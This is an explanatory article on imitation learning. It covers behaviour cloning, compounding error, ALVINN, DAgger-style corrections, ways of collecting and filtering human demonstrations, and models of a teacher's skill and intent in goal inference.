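# Learning sequential behaviour from human demonstrations: who acts, who teaches and how errors accumulate

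## What imitation learning is, and who does what in it

Imitation learning trains a system, called the learner, to act over many steps by having it copy a teacher. The teacher is usually a person, such as someone driving a car while cameras record or moving a robot arm by remote control, but it can also be a hand-written control program or another trained model. Engineers use imitation learning when the behaviour they want is easier to show than to write down as rules or as a score, and when learning by trial and error would be dangerous. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, lists grasping, walking, driving and the animation of game characters among its uses. Researchers now also train language models this way for long tasks such as repairing software.

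### The problem and the simplest method

Take a car that has to keep its lane. Ten times a second a camera delivers an image, and something has to set the steering angle. The image, with whatever else the learner receives, is the *situation* (the literature says *state*, or *observation* where the sensors miss part of what matters). The steering angle is the *action*. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every situation. The *horizon*, $T$, is the number of decisions in one attempt, so a minute of driving has $T = 600$. A *cost* between 0 and 1 measures how bad each step was: here, say, 1 if the car is over a lane line and 0 if it is not. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write the total cost of a policy $\pi$ as

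$$J(\pi) = T\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\pi}[C_\pi(s)]$$

where $C_\pi(s)$ is the expected cost of one step in situation $s$, and $d_\pi$ is the mix of situations that come up, averaged over the attempt, when $\pi$ does the driving. If the car is over the line in 2% of those situations, the expected total is 600 × 0.02 = 12. The subscript on $d_\pi$ is easy to skip past, but it matters a great deal: put a different policy in the same car on the same road, and the camera will see different things.

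In imitation learning, usually nobody specifies the cost function. The learner instead gets demonstrations, which are recordings of the teacher doing the task. Each recording is a sequence of situations paired with the teacher's actions. *Behaviour cloning* treats these pairs as an ordinary prediction problem. It splits the recordings into single pairs, shuffles them, and adjusts the policy until its predicted action in each recorded situation is close to the teacher's. For a steering angle, the usual measure of closeness is the squared difference. For a choice among a few actions, such as brake or throttle, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the teacher's choice. The action that counts as correct in a situation is the *label*. In behaviour cloning, the label is the action the teacher took, and Santana states the underlying assumption that the teacher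 acted optimally.

Behaviour cloning copies the teacher's actions without inferring their purpose. Inverse reinforcement learning, a separate branch, tries to infer that purpose. It looks for a cost function under which the recorded behaviour would have been sensible, then computes a policy that keeps the cost low. If the teacher swerves round a pothole, a cloned policy learns to swerve when it sees similar images. A system that has inferred that the teacher wants to avoid both potholes and leaving the lane could slow down for a hole it has no room to pass. Besides recordings, inverse reinforcement learning typically needs a way to try out actions, in the world or in a simulator. It also needs an assumption about how well the teacher pursues the goal, since a driver who hugs the left edge of the lane may want to be there or may just have a bad habit.

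### Why it is not ordinary prediction

A driving policy's errors change the images it sees next, whereas a program that reads handwritten postcodes can misread one envelope without affecting the next. If the policy steers a degree too far to the right, the next image comes from slightly to the right of where the teacher's camera ever was, and there is less data to support the prediction for that image. If that prediction is also off, the car moves further out, where there is even less data.

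The usual guarantees of supervised learning need training inputs and test inputs that come independently from one distribution. Here the policy's own output moves the distribution. Ross and colleagues put the difference in two lines. Behaviour cloning looks for the policy that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi^*}}[\ell(s,\pi)]$$

where $\pi^*$ is the teacher and $\ell$ measures disagreement with the teacher. Anyone who has to sit in the car would rather minimise

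$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi}}[\ell(s,\pi)].$$

The two problems differ only in the subscript, but the second is much harder. We can't compute $d_\pi$ for a real road, so the only way to sample from it is to let the policy drive. And because $\pi$ appears in both the loss and the distribution, the problem loses the convexity that makes optimisation easy, even when the loss itself is convex.

*Covariate shift* is the difference between the situations in the training data and those the learner meets when it acts ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input). It does little harm if the policy still acts correctly in the new situations, for example by steering correctly from half a metre off centre. It does harm through *compounding error*, where one mistake leads to situations in which further mistakes are more likely. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square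 of the horizon.

This is why a good score on held-out data is weaker evidence that a policy works than it would be elsewhere. A developer can set aside a tenth of the recordings, find that the policy predicts them almost perfectly, and still have a car that leaves the road, because the held-out images come from the teacher's driving too. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a severe form of this problem in policies that receive their own previous action as an input. A human driver who is braking now was almost certainly braking a moment ago, so in the recordings the previous action predicts the current one nearly every time, and the learner comes to rely on it. On the road, if the policy brakes once by mistake, that action becomes its next input and leads it to brake again, so the car keeps braking.

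Language models that act over many turns show the same drift. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) picked ten software-repair tasks at random and collected 50 runs from each model, student and expert. It converted the history at each turn into a vector and measured the distance between the student's vectors and the expert's. The distance grew as the runs went on, even though the student had already been trained by behaviour cloning on the expert. The increase is consistent with the driving story, though ten tasks is a small sample and the distance between vectors is not a count of mistakes.

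### ALVINN

Spencer and colleagues credit Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University, whose neural network ALVINN steered a converted Chevrolet van in the late 1980s, with first observing the problem. They also cite him for behaviour cloning itself, but the network in his first paper, *ALVINN*, had not learned from a human driver. It trained on 1,200 computer-generated road images that placed the vehicle at many positions and angles, many of them off-centre. A formula labelled each image with the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. That network drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus. Pomerleau was planning to train on real images while a person drove, and he warned in the paper's closing discussion that the network would need to see how to return to the road centre after a mistake, as well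 as accurate driving.

He then built the version that learns from a person, described in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. Someone drove the van at about four miles per hour for about five minutes. The network's input was the current camera image, shrunk to 30 by 32 pixels, and its label was the driver's current steering direction. Because the driver steered well and stayed in the middle of the road, the recordings contained no examples of coming back from the edge. The network could also forget what it had learned about curves after a long straight stretch.

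Pomerleau added artificial examples of the mistakes missing from the training data. Software shifted and rotated each image to make 14 more, in which the van appeared to be up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointing up to six degrees off course. The program changed the steering label for each new image so that the van would return to the point the person had been heading for. The network trained this way drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. The paper reports no comparison run without the altered images, so their contribution can only be inferred. For a later system, described in *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving* (1992), Pomerleau also added modelled examples of rare events such as passing cars. After training on two miles of highway, a network drove 21.2 miles at up to 55 miles per hour.

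In the person-trained ALVINN, the textbook case of copying a human, fourteen of every fifteen labels were steering directions that nobody had carried out. They were calculated from the teacher's actions, which worked because the geometry of a road seen from a known camera is simple. There is no comparable formula for a half-folded shirt or a half-repaired program, so the examples of recovery have to come from somewhere else, usually from letting the learner act and having the teacher step in in some way.

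### Four questions to ask of a training setup

When both the human and the machine can act, a recorded action needs a careful description. Four questions cover most of the details: whose action the machine executes, whose action becomes the label, who decides when control switches, and who changes over time. In behaviour cloning the first two have the same answer, which is probably why people treat them as one question.

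DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), introduced by Ross and colleagues, separates acting from teaching. The learner drives while the teacher supplies the correct action for every situation that comes up. This produces *on-policy data*, meaning data from situations that the learner reached by its own actions. In early rounds the teacher may also do some of the driving, under a mixture that the paper writes as $\beta\pi^* + (1-\beta)\hat\pi$. Santana spells out that this mixture is a random switch between the two drivers at each step, not an average of their steering angles. If the teacher would steer ten degrees left and the learner ten degrees right, averaging with equal weights would send the car straight on, whereas switching sends it left or right.

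People find it awkward to label actions without steering. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) object that the human has to give actions without being fully in control, so the vehicle seems to respond late and the labels probably get worse. Their alternative lets the person take over completely for a period called an *intervention*. Software can also decide when the person should take over. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) requests help based on how novel and risky the situation is. Who decides matters because fewer interventions save human effort, but as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, withholding help that the robot needs can reduce safety or leave the task unfinished.

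Some systems have no clear handover between learner and teacher. *BlenDAgger* (2026) mixes the person's correction with the robot's own action, in proportions that depend on how similar the two are, how uncertain the policy is and how much the person is intervening. For language models, the teacher is usually a stronger model. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) describes runs that the student begins and the teacher completes, and runs generated by a mixture of the two. *LLM4Cov* (2026) describes supervision from a mid-run switch as only partially on-policy. This seems right, because after the switch the stronger model is responding to situations it partly created.

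| Setup | Whose action is executed | Whose action becomes the label | Who decides when control changes hands | Who changes over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | The teacher's, for the whole recording | The teacher's executed action | Nobody; control stays with the teacher | The learner, after the recording ends |
| DAgger | The learner's, or at random the teacher's | The teacher's at every step, executed or not | A random draw whose odds follow a schedule | The learner, after each round |
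| Human-triggered takeover | The learner's until the person steps in, then the person's | The person's during the intervention | The person | The learner between rounds; the person too, with growing or shrinking trust in it |
| Machine-triggered takeover | The learner's until the software asks for help, then the person's | The person's during the intervention | The software, from its estimates of novelty and risk | The learner, and the estimates along with it |
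| Blended control | A mixture of both | The person's input or the mixture, depending on what the designers record | Nobody outright; a formula sets the shares | The learner; the person too, in getting used to the help |
| Language model corrected by a stronger one | The student's at first, then the stronger model's (or a step-by-step mixture) | The stronger model's | A sampling rule | The student; the stronger model normally stays fixed |

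The formal accounts represent the teacher as one fixed policy, $\pi^*$. This is reasonable for a frozen language model, but for a person it is an assumption that can fail, as the last column shows.

### One steering action, read four ways

Suppose a driving log records a car 0.4 metres right of the lane centre, with the driver steering two degrees left. If the driver was the teacher and knew the task, two degrees left is a reasonable label and behaviour cloning can use it directly, though it may still be a mistake. Pomerleau allowed for such mistakes in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. His program stored 200 images and made room for new ones by discarding those whose steering the network already predicted best. That rule alone would have let the driver's mistakes accumulate in the store, so the program also discarded some images at random.

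But the learner may have chosen the two degrees while the teacher watched with a hand near the wheel and did not intervene. In that case, the entry shows only that the teacher found the action tolerable. She might have steered five degrees herself. Training on this entry as if it were her choice would reinforce the learner's own habit.

Under blended control, the car may steer at an angle that neither the teacher nor the learner chose. If the teacher steers six degrees left, the learner proposes two degrees right, and the two are weighted equally, the car steers (6 − 2)/2 = 2 degrees left. That angle accurately records what the car did, but as a training label it understates the correction the teacher wanted by four degrees.

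The teacher may also have chosen the logged two degrees herself, in her first week. By the third week she steers five degrees from the same position, because she has noticed that the car drifts back too slowly. A clone that minimises squared error over equal numbers of early and late entries will settle on 3.5 degrees, which she did not choose in either week. The executed angle is the same in all four readings, so a log that holds only executed angles cannot tell them apart. Recording the teacher's input, the learner's proposal and who was in control as well would distinguish most of them. To show whether the teacher was still learning, the log would also need the date and some record of how much she had practised.

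## Collecting demonstrations

Even when the teacher is in control from start to finish, the log may not hold the action she had in mind, because she acts through a device. Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, write the recorded situations and actions as

$$(s,a) \sim \phi_x(\pi_H(s),\rho)$$

where $\pi_H$ is the person's own policy, $\rho$ is the way the world responds to actions, and $\phi_x$ is the bias that recording method $x$ adds. Joysticks make straight lines easy, for instance, so a policy cloned from joystick data partly copies the joystick.

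### Ways to record

| Method | What the recording holds | What drops out between person and learner | What the person feels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote operation (joystick, 3D mouse, virtual-reality controller) | The robot's commands, its positions and camera images | Movements that are awkward to express on the device | Usually nothing; she sees the result but feels neither contact nor the limits of the joints |
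| Moving the arm by hand | The arm's positions; the commands come from a later replay | The force she applied | Contact and joint limits, through the arm itself |
| Handheld gripper | The gripper's path and the view from a camera mounted on it | Whether a robot arm could follow that path | Contact through the tool, but no arm |
| Watching people | Video of a human body | The robot's commands, all forces, and the difference in shape and reach | Everything, but with her own hand |
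| Logs of computer use | Screenshots, clicks and keystrokes | What she read, remembered or considered | Changes on the screen at once; later effects perhaps never |

Moving the arm by hand, which roboticists call kinesthetic teaching, records no commands because the motors only hold up the arm's weight while the person pushes it. To get action labels, Li and colleagues reset the scene and had the robot follow the recorded positions. The action at each step was the difference between the recorded position and the arm's current one, $a_t = p_t^{\text{demo}} - p_t$. Replaying also gives camera images without the teacher's hand in them.

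Replay works badly for tasks that depend on force. When someone presses the pump of a hand-sanitizer bottle, the recording captures the path of the push but not its strength, so the replaying robot may not press far enough. Li and colleagues had no force sensor, so they replayed the task a second time, adding the error from the first replay to the commands. The robot then worked the pump, but the recorded actions were jerky and made poor labels. Puppeteering avoids this problem. The person moves one arm, a second arm copies it, and the computer records the commands sent to the second arm.

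Video needs the most conversion, because software has to reconstruct the whole mapping from the source data to the robot's own actions, which Gao and colleagues call *action correspondence*. *Imitating What Works* (2026) tries each reconstructed motion on a simulated robot before training on it. In a common failure, the robot gripped an object from one side, later had to turn it towards that same side, and drove its wrist into the table. No controller could have fixed this, because the robot's shape made the motion impossible. The simulation also caught motions that the tracking software had misread. When such errors stayed in the training data, the policy's predictions became much worse.

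In computer use, by contrast, a software agent can issue the same clicks and keystrokes as a person, so the actions need almost no conversion, but the recording misses some of the information the person used. A log may record that she clicked "approve" forty seconds after opening an invoice, but not which line she checked or that she remembered the supplier from last month.

Li and colleagues also compared the policies that each method produces. One person, equally practised in all the methods, gave 100 demonstrations per method on each of three tasks, switching methods every ten demonstrations. Hand-guided data gave the best policies for opening a drawer and turning over a glass, but fell behind on the sanitizer pump. Twelve students who tried the methods found hand guidance the least mentally demanding and the most physically demanding, and most would choose remote operation for collecting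 a large dataset. Li and colleagues therefore suggest mixing a little hand-guided data with more from remote operation, and report an average gain of 20% over data from one method. On the glass task, though, 100 mixed demonstrations gave 75% success, five points above 100 hand-guided ones, which is a difference of one trial out of the 20 run for each policy.

Hand guidance isn't always best, even for getting a clean recording. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), eight people recorded 168 demonstrations by hand guidance, joystick or hand gestures, and the robot then replayed them. For picking up a peg, joystick recordings succeeded in 99.2% of replays and hand-guided ones in 88.0%. For wrapping a cable, hand-guided recordings succeeded more often (58.1% against 53.1%) and took about 24 seconds each, compared with over a minute by joystick. Nobody trained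 a policy on these recordings, so the ranking may not hold for policies learned from them.

### Coverage, recovery and consistency

Chernova and Thomaz (2014), in *Robot Learning from Human Teachers*, say the data should represent the states and actions the robot will encounter, but acknowledge that no teacher can demonstrate every situation. In practice, this means varying the conditions that will vary in use, above all the starting conditions, such as the object's position, the arm's pose and the other items on the table.

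Most good teachers, like ALVINN's driver, record few recoveries from mistakes. One remedy is to start some demonstrations from a bad position, such as with the gripper already closed on nothing. If the teacher makes the mistake herself, the recording should start after it, or the policy will learn the mistake along with the recovery. Some researchers instead add noise to the robot's movements during recording, so that the teacher has to keep correcting them.

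Wide coverage can conflict with consistency. If one teacher lifts mugs by the handle and another by the rim, a clone may average them and reach for a point in between. Li and colleagues measure this variation by comparing each recorded action with the average action in the most similar recorded situations. On the two tasks without strong contact forces, their hand-guided data had relatively low variation by that measure, while remote operation covered a wider range of situations. A collector wants data from many different situations, with much the same response whenever a situation recurs. Telling all teachers to use the handle improves consistency without narrowing the range of positions covered, whereas telling them all to start from the same spot makes the data look consistent but reduces coverage.

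### What happens when failed attempts go in the bin

Most projects train only on successes, and the filter often acts before there is a dataset at all, because people simply record until they have enough good attempts. This changes the behaviour that the learner copies. By Bayes' rule, the recordings that survive follow the policy

$$\pi_{\text{kept}}(a \mid s) = \pi^*(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(\text{success} \mid s,a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)}$$

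where both probabilities assume that the teacher carries on to the end. Suppose that in 100 attempts a teacher grabs a cup quickly 60 times, with 30 successes, and approaches it slowly 40 times, with 36 successes. The kept set holds 30 quick grabs and 36 slow ones. A faithful clone will approach slowly 55% of the time, where the teacher did so 40% of the time, and its expected success is about 72%, against her 66%. Here the filter has made the copy better than the original.

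Keeping only successful attempts also makes hard situations rarer in the data. Suppose half of 100 attempts start with the cup in easy reach and succeed 90% of the time, and the other half start with it against a wall and succeed 30% of the time. The filter keeps 45 easy attempts and 15 hard ones, so the share of hard starts falls from half to a quarter, although they are where the learner needs the most help. The filter also keeps lucky grabs along with skilful ones, and it discards the good parts of failed attempts, such as a neat recovery from a slip ten seconds before an unrelated spill. Filtering for speed or smoothness as well is even riskier, since recoveries tend to be slow and uneven.

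Zhao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CARF*, try to use the good parts of failed attempts. They train a model to estimate progress through the task, then score each short stretch of a failed attempt by how far the estimate rises. The policy imitates the high-scoring stretches, a separate term in the loss pushes it away from the low-scoring ones, and training ignores those in between. Miyamoto, Suzuki and Ogata (2026), in *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?*, keep whole failed attempts but select those most similar to successes according to their network. They hypothesise that near misses best show what separates failure from success. Both methods need failed attempts that have been stored and labelled as failures, which is an easy precaution even for a team that currently clones only successes.

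### How much the quality of the data matters

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) is still the standard controlled study. Its datasets and code are called robomimic. One experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations of each task by remote control, and six others (two good, two adequate and two inexperienced) recorded 50 each. The results below are for Square, a simulated task in which an arm picks up a square nut and fits it over a rod. The right-hand column shows results for cloning with a network that also carries information forward from earlier steps.

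| Demonstrations | Plain behaviour cloning | Cloning with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 100 from the two inexperienced operators | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| 100 from the two good operators | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Both of these together (200) | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| 300 from all six | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| 200 from the one experienced operator | 78.7% | 84.0% |

With the same amount of data, plain cloning scored nearly 37 points higher on the better pair's demonstrations than on the weaker pair's. Adding the weaker pair's 100 demonstrations to the better pair's lowered plain cloning's score by 12 points but raised the score of the network with memory by seven. So whether a demonstration counts as bad data depends partly on the learner. The seven-point gain is less certain, because each figure averages three training runs that differed by several points. All the figures are also somewhat inflated, because each policy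 was tested repeatedly during training and its best score was reported.

In the same study, one operator recorded two attempts at moving a can to a bin from each of 100 starting positions, one successful and one in which the can ended up outside the bin. Plain cloning, which copies successes and failures alike, reached a 64.0% success rate when trained on all 200 attempts.

More recent work has tested whether software can find the bad demonstrations. In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, Bedi (2026) took scripted demonstrations of carrying an object to a goal in a simple simulator and altered 40% of them so that the gripper opened on the way. Policies trained on clean data succeeded 62.7% of the time, compared with 36.0% for those trained on the mixture. Of seven automatic filters, the best compared each demonstration with its nearest neighbour, using features that included the path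 through the task, and raised success to 48.0%. A filter for smooth movement rated the faulty demonstrations above the clean ones, presumably because an arm can drop something without jerking. Another filter spotted the faults nearly as well as the best one, but the policy trained on the data it selected succeeded only 37.3% of the time. The audit used three training runs per condition and no human data. A direct check on whether the object reached the goal should have caught every fault, so the results matter most where nobody recorded the outcome or where success is hard to define.

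*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) also found that intuitive measures of quality sometimes did worse than choosing demonstrations at random. It instead uses the outcomes of running the trained policy to estimate which demonstrations helped. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) estimates how strongly each recorded action affects the policy's predictions on a separate validation set. It reports success rates up to 23.2% higher in robomimic's simulated tasks, and up to 30.0% higher on a real robot, than filters that use only situations and actions. Both methods judge a demonstration by its effect on the policy. This seems the right test, but it requires training a policy before filtering can start.

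### Guided and unguided novices

People giving demonstrations often don't know what the learner still needs to learn. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, measured this with *teaching efficiency*, the fraction of test conditions the robot can handle divided by the number of demonstrations. A teacher whose robot succeeds from 90% of the test positions after nine demonstrations scores 0.9/9 = 10%.

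In the first experiment, 30 people with no background in robotics guided a small robot arm through a flat maze by hand. The robot had to learn to reach the goal from anywhere in a start zone, and was tested from 140 points. Each person taught under three conditions: without feedback, with a picture after each demonstration showing the starting points from which the robot would now succeed or fail, and with that picture plus rules about where to demonstrate next. Median efficiency was 7.6% without feedback, 13.4% with the picture and 14% with the rules added. The paper reports that adding the picture improved efficiency by about 180%, but 13.4 is 1.76 times 7.6, so the gain is 76%. Without feedback, people tended to stop too early.

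In the second experiment, 36 people at a plant nursery taught a full-size robot arm to remove plants from a tray of 100. They were split into four groups of nine, and each person taught three sessions of up to 15 minutes. The first group saw no attempts by the robot until a session ended. The second watched it try to remove the plant they had just demonstrated, and the third chose which plants to test. The fourth watched it try the four corners and the centre of the tray after every demonstration. The groups' mean efficiencies were, in that order, 12.8%, 13.9%, 15.3% and 23.5%. The mean with the fixed test was about 68% higher than the average of the other three (the paper's figure of 169% is again a ratio).

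People who watched the fixed test gave only six redundant demonstrations in total, against 39 to 54 in the other groups. They also left more of the tray untaught: 827 plants over 27 sessions, or about 31 per session, compared with about 18 in the group without feedback. Five test attempts at 25 seconds each take about two minutes, so a 15-minute session had room for at most seven demonstrations. The feedback made each demonstration more useful, but on these figures it did not produce a more capable robot within the time allowed. Efficiency is the right measure when demonstrations are scarce, but here time was scarce too. With this kind of feedback, the teacher also adapts to the learner, so later demonstrations may differ from earlier ones.

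### Spending 100 demonstrations

Suppose a robot must pick up a cup that can stand on any of 100 squares of a table, and there is time for 100 demonstrations. Plan A uses them all on one square. Plan B spreads them over 20 squares, with four ordinary pickups and one recovery at each. Each recovery starts with the gripper closed beside the cup, and the teacher opens it, backs off and tries again.

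Plan A gives a precise estimate of the teacher's movement at its one square. If her grip position varies with a standard deviation of 10 millimetres, the average of 100 demonstrations has a standard error of $10/\sqrt{100} = 1$ millimetre, compared with 5 millimetres for the average of four. But the data don't show how the movement depends on the cup's position. A policy that ignored the camera and replayed the average movement would fit them about as well as one that used the camera. If demonstrations at one square also prepare the robot for the four squares next to it, the robot can handle 5 squares out of 100. In Sena and Howard's terms, the other 95 are *undemonstrated states*, and nearly every recording after the first few is an *ambiguous demonstration*, one that adds little or nothing. Held-out recordings from the same square would not reveal the problem.

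On the same assumption, Plan B reaches up to 20 × 5 = 100 squares, or fewer if the neighbourhoods overlap. A policy that ignored the camera would now fit the training data badly. The 5 millimetres probably overstates the loss of precision, because the learner can pool what the squares have in common. The 20 recoveries show the learner what to do after a missed grip, which Plan A's demonstrations do only if the teacher happened to fumble. The recoveries don't cover a cup that has fallen over. Neither plan includes a second kind of cup, and as Gao and colleagues note, recognising a new cup is not enough to determine how to grip it.

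Plan B is the better use of the time unless a fixture always holds the cup in the same place. In that case Plan A's precision is worth having, though replacing some of its 100 repeats with recovery demonstrations would still be more useful.

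## Assumptions about the teacher's skill and intent

Even a well-spread set of demonstrations records only what the teacher did, not what she was trying to do or how close she came. *Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers* (Cederborg, 2017) gives the example of someone who throws a basketball at a hoop and usually misses. A learner that copies her throws will usually miss too, but one that works out her goal can aim for the hoop. Cederborg argues more broadly that every method of learning from people relies on an interpretation of their behaviour, whether or not its designers state it.

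There are two common assumptions about the teacher's skill and two about her intent. They matter in different ways to behaviour cloning and to *goal inference*, the attempt to recover what the teacher wanted.

| Assumption about the teacher | For behaviour cloning | For goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| She is optimal | Training doesn't need it, but if it is false the copy has her faults | A single slip rules out the true goal |
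| She errs at random, and less often when errors cost more | Training doesn't need it, though it gives the copy a way to do better than she does | The standard assumption; it needs an estimate of how error-prone she is |
| She acts for the task's sake | Needed if the copy is to do the task without detours | Her choices show what she values |
| She acts in order to instruct | The copy reproduces her teaching gestures along with the task | The options she passed over are evidence too |

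Cloning trains a policy without referring to a goal, so when textbooks say that it assumes an optimal teacher, they are describing what would make the copy worth having. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) gives *replicating* the expert's behaviour as the main objective, so cloning aims at the teacher's performance, good or bad. Losey, in *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans*, describes human teaching data as generally noisy and often worse than the policy people want the robot to learn. Goal inference, by contrast, requires a model of the teacher because it has to specify how likely each action would be under each possible goal.

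### Random errors and the Boltzmann model

The usual model of an imperfect teacher is the *Boltzmann* or noisy-choice model. Let $Q(a)$ be the value of action $a$, meaning the total reward the teacher can expect after taking it (reward is cost with the sign reversed). Then

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(b)}}$$

At $\beta = 0$ the teacher picks actions at random, and when $\beta$ is large she almost always picks the best one. In between, she often makes small mistakes but rarely serious ones.

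Suppose a teacher can put a cup on the shelf or in the sink. Either she wants it within reach, which makes the shelf better by 1, or she wants it washed, which makes the sink better by 1. The learner starts with even odds and sees her choose the shelf. By Bayes' rule, its belief that she wants the cup within reach becomes

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+1} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta}}$$

which is 73% at $\beta = 1$ and 99.3% at $\beta = 5$.

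If the teacher's true $\beta$ is 1 but the learner assumes 5, she picks the worse option 27% of the time, and each such choice, seen on its own, leaves the learner 99.3% sure of the wrong goal. More observations reduce this error only slowly. After three choices, the majority still favours the wrong goal 18% of the time, and a two-to-one majority is again enough to make the learner 99.3% sure.

Overestimating $\beta$ is much worse than underestimating it. A standard penalty for a belief is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. A learner that ignored the teacher's choice would have a penalty of 0.69. After one choice, the average penalty is 0.58 with the correct $\beta$ of 1 and 0.61 with an assumed $\beta$ of 0.5. With an assumed $\beta$ of 5 it is 1.35, which is worse than ignoring the choice. All these values of $\beta$ lead to the same action here if the learner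 simply acts on the more likely goal. Overconfidence is harmful when the learner has to decide whether to ask again, or whether to risk an action that would be bad under the other goal.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found the same asymmetry in simulated grid worlds, and proved that after a suboptimal choice the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises. Their remedy is to calibrate $\beta$ by telling people which goal to pursue, watching how reliably they pursue it, and fitting $\beta$ to the result. In simulation, the fitted value gave much better inferences than a default of 1 when the teacher was very noisy. A fitted value also helped with real people, who don't follow the Boltzmann formula. Many systems still skip this step. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering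 Rationality* (2026) notes that standard methods treat $\beta$ as one fixed number for all the human feedback.

Modelling the teacher as noisy is much safer than modelling the teacher as optimal. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that inference that assumes an optimal teacher is not robust to any departure from that assumption, whereas the Boltzmann model is robust to many kinds of departure. However, none of the standard models is robust to errors about how actions change the world or how heavily the teacher discounts the future.

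The Boltzmann model also doesn't account for errors that always go in the same direction. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because she can't see a better one further off. A learner that models her as Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 10$ infers that the near reward is worth nearly as much as the far one. In that paper's tests, using the wrong model of the person did far more harm than the irrationality itself. This is consistent with the results of Ghosal and colleagues, who compared a fitted $\beta$ with a default one. A lower $\beta$ makes the learner less confident in its wrong inference, but correcting that inference requires a model of short-sightedness.

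### Why many goals fit the same behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, far too many reward functions usually fit the demonstrations. A reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration because it makes every behaviour optimal. Multiplying all rewards by ten also leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged.

Problems arise when different rewards fit the recordings equally well but imply different behaviour elsewhere. A teacher who carries a cup around a laptop may be protecting electronics, keeping clear of all objects, or favouring the side of the table near the window. All three aims explain her path, but they would lead to different paths if the laptop were replaced with a book on the other side of the table. More recordings of the original arrangement won't show which aim she has, however skilled she is.

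Noise helps a little here, because a noisy teacher gets unimportant choices wrong more often and so reveals how much she cares about each one. An optimal teacher reveals only which option she ranks first. But in the Boltzmann formula $\beta$ and $Q$ appear only as a product, so demonstrations alone can't determine both. A careful teacher with mild preferences behaves exactly like a careless one with strong preferences. Calibration avoids this problem by fixing the reward in advance.

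Even if a learner correctly infers the teacher's reward function, it may be a mistake to pursue it. Cederborg gives the example of a teacher eating candy in front of the television. She may not want the learner to do the same, and she certainly doesn't want it to find a way to damage teeth more efficiently.

### Doing a task and showing it

People behave differently when they know that someone will learn from them. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) had 58 people cross a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the participant two points, which makes eight possible sets of rules. The participants knew which colours were safe. Some earned money only for their own points, while others also earned money for the points a second person would score on a new grid after watching them.

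The first group took efficient routes, while the second took detours to cross several safe colours. The second group also often returned to tiles it had already visited, averaging 1.38 revisits against the first group's 0.10. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which does not assume that the demonstrator is teaching, recovered the rules more accurately from the second group's routes.

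Those loops would be a fault in data for behaviour cloning. Ho and colleagues did not train a cloning policy, but one fitted to such routes would presumably loop too, even when nobody is watching. An instruction such as "show the robot clearly" may therefore make demonstrations better for goal inference but worse for cloning.

A learner can also take into account that it is being taught. Ho, Cushman and colleagues write in later work that a shared understanding that the actor means to convey something gives her pauses and repetitions their significance. In *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021) built a learner that updates on both the example the teacher chose and the ones she passed over. They prove that it learns faster than an ordinary learner if the teacher chooses helpful examples, and report an advantage with human teachers too.

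*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares two ways a robot can misread its teacher. It can mistake a *literal* teacher, who acts only to do the task, for an *instructing* teacher, who acts to show the robot something, or the reverse. In the paper's example, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. It knows that the pavement is always allowed, and the two routes are equally good. If grass is allowed, a literal teacher takes either route with equal probability, while an instructing teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees the teacher on the pavement. If it assumes a literal teacher, its belief that grass is forbidden rises to 1/(1 + ½) = 67%. If it assumes an instructing teacher, the belief rises to 100%.

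If the teacher is instructing, a robot that reads her demonstrations literally is too cautious but leans toward the correct conclusion. If she is literal and grass is allowed, half of her demonstrations leave a robot that assumes she is instructing certain of something false.

Milli and Dragan prove that the asymmetry is general. Call a learner literal or instructing after the kind of teacher it assumes. Let $U_{hr}$ be the payoff that teacher and learner share, where $h$ describes the teacher, $r$ describes the learner, and each is 0 for literal and 1 for instructing. Then

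$$U_{11} \ge U_{10} \ge U_{00} \ge U_{01}$$

A learner that expects instruction is by definition the best match for an instructing teacher. With a literal learner, an instructing teacher still does at least as well as a literal teacher, because she adapts her behaviour to that learner. The best match for a literal teacher is a literal learner, so the worst pairing is a literal teacher with a learner that expects instruction.

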